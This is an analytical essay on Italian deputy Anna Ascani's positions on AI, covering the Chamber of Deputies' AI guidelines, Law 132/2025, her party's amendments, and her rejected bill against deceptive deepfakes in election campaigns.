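### "Augmented intelligence" and its critics

Ascani uses "augmented intelligence" to mean AI that increases what people can do and leaves the decisions to them. When the committee took up the guidelines, she said that AI must support people and "never replace the judgment of those who use it", Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. She had earlier warned in Il Sole 24 Ore that uncritical use of AI in parliament would put citizens' trust at risk. At the 2025 book launch she listed dangers including social control, loss of privacy and jobs, and deepfakes in election campaigns. She argued for letting AI in "with the rules that we choose" instead of trying to stop it.

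Making users responsible has a clear advantage, because a deputy who signs a parliamentary question with an invented citation cannot blame the software. But people can only take real responsibility for what they can check. Luciano Violante, a former President of the Chamber, made this point at the same event, saying that human checks must be competent or the control is only apparent, and that deputies are often less prepared than the Chamber's staff. He wanted the leaders of the parliamentary groups to organise training. So far the committee has provided the guidelines and a regularly updated information platform, which will probably be most useful to deputies who already take an interest.

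#### Handing over the drafting

Blitz quotidiano's *L'intelligenza artificiale aiuterà i nostri politici a scrivere le leggi* asked why some of the best-paid politicians in the world, with dozens of assistants and officials, need software to write clear laws. It quoted the reply that AI will not replace people in writing laws, but treated this as the bare minimum. The complaint about pay is not very strong, since deputies have always had help with drafting and what matters is whether they understand the text and can defend it.

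Constitutional lawyers have a more serious concern. *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process* distinguishes AI that assists a legislature, AI that augments its members' abilities and AI that makes decisions. It concludes that assistive AI with proper safeguards poses fewer problems than people commonly believe, but that augmenting members' abilities may compromise fundamental constitutional principles. This is awkward for Ascani, whose slogan refers to augmentation, although most of what she describes, particularly Norma, is closer to assistance. MSE is harder to classify, because a tool that helps write an amendment may also influence what the deputy proposes. Verrigno argues that AI radically changes both the amendment as an institution and parliament itself.

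Bresciani (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale in Parlamento*, is more relaxed and considers AI constitutionally neutral as long as its contributions remain open to public debate. This seems a good test for MSE. Deputies can debate an amendment whoever drafted it, but they need time to read it, and they would have less time for each one if the tool greatly increased the number of amendments.

#### Errors

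The Chamber does not deny that its tools can make mistakes. Its safeguards are verified source documents, human review and the questions in the guidelines. Luna gave an example of why deputies need these safeguards. While preparing for the book launch, Luna asked several chatbots about the book, and one replied that 115 parliaments were already experimenting with AI. According to Luna, the figure was about digitalisation. Because the figure was real, a quick search might have seemed to confirm the answer.

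These safeguards are sensible, but nobody outside the Chamber can tell how well they work without test results. Even a simple figure would help, such as how many of DepuChat's answers to 500 typical questions were wrong.

#### Reliance on suppliers

The committee first responded to dependence on big companies by working with universities, although it let them build on commercial models. It is not clear which models the three tools use now. According to Piccioli, the committee ends the guidelines by raising the issue of the concentration of infrastructure, data and models in the hands of non-European companies, and describes European digital sovereignty as a condition for the independence of democratic institutions. The eight principles had left sovereignty out. However, the guidelines let deputies choose their own tools, so an office can keep using an American chatbot.

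## What does Ascani want AI law to do?

Ascani wants AI law to make companies disclose how they build their systems and to punish people who use AI to deceive voters. She also wants European governments to pay for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. She has won little of this so far. Her party voted against Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law, and a Chamber committee recommended rejecting her bill on election campaigns.

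### "Neither apocalyptic nor integrated"

Ascani's 2024 phrase "neither apocalyptic nor integrated", which ANSA reported, alludes to *Apocalittici e integrati*, Umberto Eco's 1964 book about mass culture, including comics, television and pop songs. Eco's "apocalyptics" were intellectuals who saw mass culture as the end of real culture. The "integrated" welcomed it because it reached everyone, and some of them made their living from it. Eco thought both sides judged mass culture as a whole when they should have studied how particular works were made and what effect they had.

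For AI, this means judging each use separately, which is roughly what the committee did when it asked for prototypes. The phrase is less useful as a guide to legislation, because hardly any politician claims to be at either extreme. Ascani was still using the idea at a conference on work and AI on 2 December 2026, where she rejected both an apocalyptic approach and "blind enthusiasm", according to an Adnkronos report carried in Zazoom's *Ai Ascani* (2026). Her argument against enthusiasm was that inequality has grown between people who have access to AI and people who do not.

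### How Law 132/2025 passed

Giorgia Meloni's government approved the bill in April 2024. The bill sets general principles for AI in Italy and adds rules for particular fields, such as health care. It also authorises the government to adapt Italian law to the AI Act by decree.

The Senate first passed the bill on 20 March 2025. The Chamber amended it and approved it on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The PD voted against, and Ascani spoke in the final declarations of vote. The amended text went back to the Senate, which approved it on 17 September. The law took effect on 10 October.

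The PD did get some of what it wanted. Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier the party's deputies issued on the day of the Chamber vote, lists four successes:

- The National Cybersecurity Agency must give priority to Italian and European organisations when it develops AI.
- The law supports Italian businesses, particularly small and medium-sized ones.
- The law adds no duties to those already set at European level.
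- The Chamber deleted a general requirement to place AI systems on servers in Italy.

The third of these was awkward for Ascani, because much of what she asked for would have gone further than European law.

### Transparency of algorithms and training

The PD proposed amendments on the transparency of algorithms and of how companies train them. Ascani argued in the Chamber that technology is not neutral, because somebody has put the numbers in order. She said she could not understand why the government kept refusing to include transparency in the law's definitions. She asked whether the government was answering to Italians or to a friend outside Europe who tries to lay down the law in Italy through tweets and a social network. She presumably meant Elon Musk, the owner of X.

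Deputati PD record the government's refusals but not its reasons, and offer no evidence for the insinuation. A more mundane explanation is that the law takes its definitions of an AI system and an AI model from the AI Act, so adding transparency would have made the Italian definitions different from the European ones. Depending on the wording, a company might also have argued that an opaque system did not meet the definition and so fell outside the law.

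Article 3 of the law already makes transparency a general principle for AI systems and the data and processes behind them. Ascani's complaint is still partly justified, because a company can easily ignore a principle that comes with no specific duty or penalty. The AI Act is more useful because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation for regulators. This is part of what Ascani wanted, though it does not let the public see how a model works.

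Ascani's position is therefore close to the AI Act's, except that she would require more disclosure. Her party credits the European Union with being the first to try to regulate AI, and it objected to the Italian law mostly because the law added too little money and protection. Press reports of her speeches in November and December 2026 do not mention the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's high-risk duties, or the decrees under Law 132/2025, so her views on both are unclear.

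### Money, workers and authors

The PD's first objection was that the law came with no new money. It contrasted this with €100 billion that France had made available for AI. The comparison is unfair because the French figure was mostly private investment pledges, which the Italian state budget would not include either. The law does allow up to €1 billion of investment in AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, but that money comes from an existing venture capital fund and goes to companies, so it does not help a town hall that wants to use AI.

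This matters most in the south. Deputati PD say that almost a third of municipalities there are insolvent or close to it, with particularly serious problems in Campania, Sicily and Calabria. The law encourages public offices to use AI to work faster, but an office that cannot pay for basic services is unlikely to do so without extra funds or staff.

Ascani told the Chamber that AI could make workplaces safer and reduce deaths at work, but that the bill did nothing about this. She also warned that AI could replace jobs, particularly creative ones. Andrea Casu, a PD deputy who reported on the bill for the opposition, wanted investment in training at work and in schools.

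The party went too far when it called protection for workers "completely absent". The law requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, says that AI should improve working conditions and protect workers' health, and sets up an observatory to study its effects on employment. But the party was right about the larger problem, because none of this helps somebody who has already lost a job to AI.

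Ascani said the governing parties had been open to stronger copyright protection until the government refused. The law protects works that people make with AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort. For AI training, it refers to the existing copyright exceptions, so it changes very little for a novelist worried about chatbots. Under those exceptions, a company can generally copy works it has lawful access to unless the owner has opted out.

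The PD also wanted a single independent authority for AI, but the law names two government agencies, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. The party argued that no government should control AI through its own agency, whoever is prime minister. This concern is reasonable because ministries and police forces use AI too, and a regulator that depends on the government may hesitate to investigate them.

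### A European cloud and European models

Ascani's most ambitious demand is for technology that Europe owns. In the Chamber she called for a European cloud, meaning data centres that rent out computing power and storage, and for European large language models. Otherwise, she said, Italians could only choose which empire to be a colony of. She wanted the 27 EU countries to invest together because she thought only Europe as a whole was big enough to compete.

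This explains why the PD was happy to remove the requirement for servers in Italy. Even a server in Milan can be under foreign control, because American courts can order an American company that owns it to hand over data, wherever the company stores them. The party wanted stronger protection for strategic data instead, but the government did not provide it. The law still encourages public bodies to buy from suppliers that process critical data in Italy.

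By December 2026 Ascani was calling AI the "number one" geopolitical question. She warned that Europe could become a colony of China or the United States, and called for a third way. According to Zazoom, she also said that Italy invests a few million while the world invests hundreds of billions. Her figure understates Italy's investment, given the €1 billion in Law 132/2025, but the gap she described is real.

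Ascani has explained the danger better than the remedy. A European cloud would still run mostly on American chips, and a European model would have to be good enough for people to choose it over ChatGPT. Governments could require public offices to use the European model, but those offices would have to use it even if it were worse. She has not said how much Europe should spend or how much quality it should give up for independence. A realistic first step might be to secure European systems for the most sensitive public work, such as defence and health records, and let other users choose.

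### The bill against deceptive campaign content

On 23 January 2025, Ascani, Braga and colleagues (2025) proposed adding rules on AI to Italy's law on election propaganda. Their bill, *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212* (C. 2212), has 25 signatories, all from the PD.

From the day the authorities call an election or referendum, it would ban anyone from creating or spreading deceptive AI content aimed at voters. The ban would cover false material about politicians, candidates and parties, and content that could manipulate the campaign through "false representations or false contextualisations". It would apply to elections at every level, from town councils to the European Parliament.

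Enforcement would fall to AGCOM, Italy's independent communications regulator, which could impose fines. Victims of a deepfake would have a fast procedure:

1. The victim asks the website or platform to remove the content and sends AGCOM the same request.
2. The platform has 24 hours to act.
3. If it does not, AGCOM can order internet providers to block access, without first hearing the other side. The bill allows at most 30 minutes to carry out the order.

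The speed makes sense because a correction is of little use after the vote. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader appeared to discuss rigging the vote. Nobody knows whether it changed the result, but even a 24-hour delay in correcting it would have taken up half the time left.

The blocking powers are the bill's main weakness. They apply to domain names and IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, so an internet provider can cut off a website but can't remove one video from YouTube. AGCOM would have to choose between blocking a whole platform during an election campaign and relying on the platform to cooperate. The powers closely resemble those in Italy's 2023 law against pirated sports broadcasts, under which the authorities accidentally blocked Google Drive in October 2024. A similar mistake could block a party's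 website in the last days of a campaign. The bill provides for a way to complain, but the complaint might come too late.

The drafting also has problems. The bill bans deceptive content but, two articles later, requires people to label the same content as AI-generated. Another paragraph requires a notice at the beginning and end of anything made partly with AI, including text. It does not expressly limit this to deceptive material or election campaigns, so read literally, it could apply to a leaflet that a candidate had corrected with ChatGPT.

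The bill exempts news, teaching and political satire if the broadcaster or publication warns its audience that the content may not be authentic. It is less clear whether an ordinary person could post a satirical video. The bill also rules out new public spending. A few months later, Ascani's party attacked the government's AI law for doing the same. AGCOM would receive a share of the fines, but it would need staff before it could collect any.

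### Why the committee recommended rejection

On 18 February 2026 the constitutional affairs committee decided to recommend that the Chamber reject the bill by Ascani and colleagues. The committee's rapporteur was Paolo Emilio Russo of Forza Italia, one of the governing parties. The committee chose to report orally, so the best explanation in writing is the opinion of the transport and telecommunications committee, which the Chamber printed with the bill. The productive activities committee also opposed the bill, without giving reasons, while the culture committee had no objection.

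The transport committee agreed with the aim of fighting disinformation, but objected that the bill overlapped with the AI Act and Law 132/2025 and used different, sometimes stricter definitions. It also said the powers the bill gave AGCOM could conflict with those of the two government agencies and the European AI Office. Finally, it criticised the bill for referring to unspecified international standards for labels, because the AI Act relies on European standards bodies.

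| | Bill C. 2212 | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive deepfakes in campaigns | Banned once the authorities call the vote | The AI Act generally allows deepfakes if they carry a label |
| Who must label | Anyone responsible for publishing AI content | People and organisations using AI professionally |
| Prison | One to four years for spreading deceptive AI content to distort a campaign or its result | One to five years for harming someone with a deepfake; two to six for using AI to deceive someone out of voting freely |
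| Supervision | AGCOM | Mainly the two government agencies and the European AI Office |

The committee was right about the overlap, particularly on labels and criminal penalties. Two sets of labelling rules would confuse campaigns without telling voters much more. But existing law leaves gaps. The AI Act's labelling duty does not cover personal, non-professional use, so it may not apply to a supporter who makes a fake video at home. The new deepfake offence requires harm to a person, which would be hard to prove for, say, a fake video of a crowd booing an unnamed minister.

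The committee also relied on the AI Act's classification of systems that influence voters as high-risk. This classification was never a very good answer to deepfakes, because it covers only systems intended to influence votes, and most people would make a deepfake with an ordinary image or video generator. It is weaker now that the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. Italy's next general election is due by the end of 2027, so the campaign could be over, or nearly over, before the duties apply.

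The objection about AGCOM continues the argument over Law 132/2025. Ascani and her party had wanted an independent authority for AI, and in the election bill they chose AGCOM, which is independent. It was a natural choice because it already enforces campaign airtime rules and coordinates the supervision of online platforms in Italy under EU law. The government could settle the question of powers by telling the three bodies how to cooperate.

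A narrower bill would have been easier to defend. It could have adopted the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, extended the labelling duty to everyone during campaigns, and given AGCOM a quick way to order platforms to remove individual items. The committee could have amended the bill this way, but it proposed rejecting the whole text. The full Chamber makes the final decision, and it is unclear whether it has voted.

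### The speech in Brussels

Ascani put her case to other parliaments on 18 November 2026, in the European Parliament's chamber in Brussels, at the World e-Parliament Conference, a global forum on digital technology in parliaments. L'Opinionista's *Intelligenza artificiale e Parlamenti, a Bruxelles Ascani ne parla con Benanti* (2026) announced that she would also discuss the subject there with Paolo Benanti, the first witness at her inquiry, and Cecilia Strada, a PD member of the European Parliament.

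According to AISE's *world e-parliament conference*, a news agency report on the speech, Ascani said that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the data, computing power and talent behind AI. She wanted strong universities and public research so that knowledge would not stay in private laboratories. Nestor Maslej had already told her inquiry how far industry had overtaken universities. Good universities alone will not reverse that, because researchers also need computing power and companies may hire the excellent people that public laboratories train.

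Ascani said that protecting young people was "only half of the task" and that the other half belonged to schools, which need investment, above all in teachers. Law 132/2025 deals mainly with protection, by requiring a parent's consent for children under 14 to use AI. A teacher can help with problems that consent does not address, such as a pupil who believes whatever a chatbot says.

She also spoke about women, calling for action against deepfakes, equal access to technology and efforts to reduce prejudice in the material AI learns from. On work, she said a person must be responsible for any decision that affects someone's rights, and asked for investment in training and social protection, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. The labour committee had reached much the same conclusion in 2025. Neither report of the speech mentions a budget or a specific law.

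### Catastrophic risk

In the published accounts of these speeches, Ascani does not discuss AI that could cause mass deaths or escape human control. The election bill does not deal with these risks either. Ascani may have said more on 17 September 2026, when she recorded an interview with Radio Radicale about the risks of AI, *I rischi dell'AI, intervista ad Anna Ascani* (2026).

Some of her proposals could help with such risks. An independent authority with access to training methods would be better able to notice a dangerous model than one that relied on the developer's assurances. Her rule that a person must be responsible for decisions is less helpful, because it assumes that people can still overrule the system.
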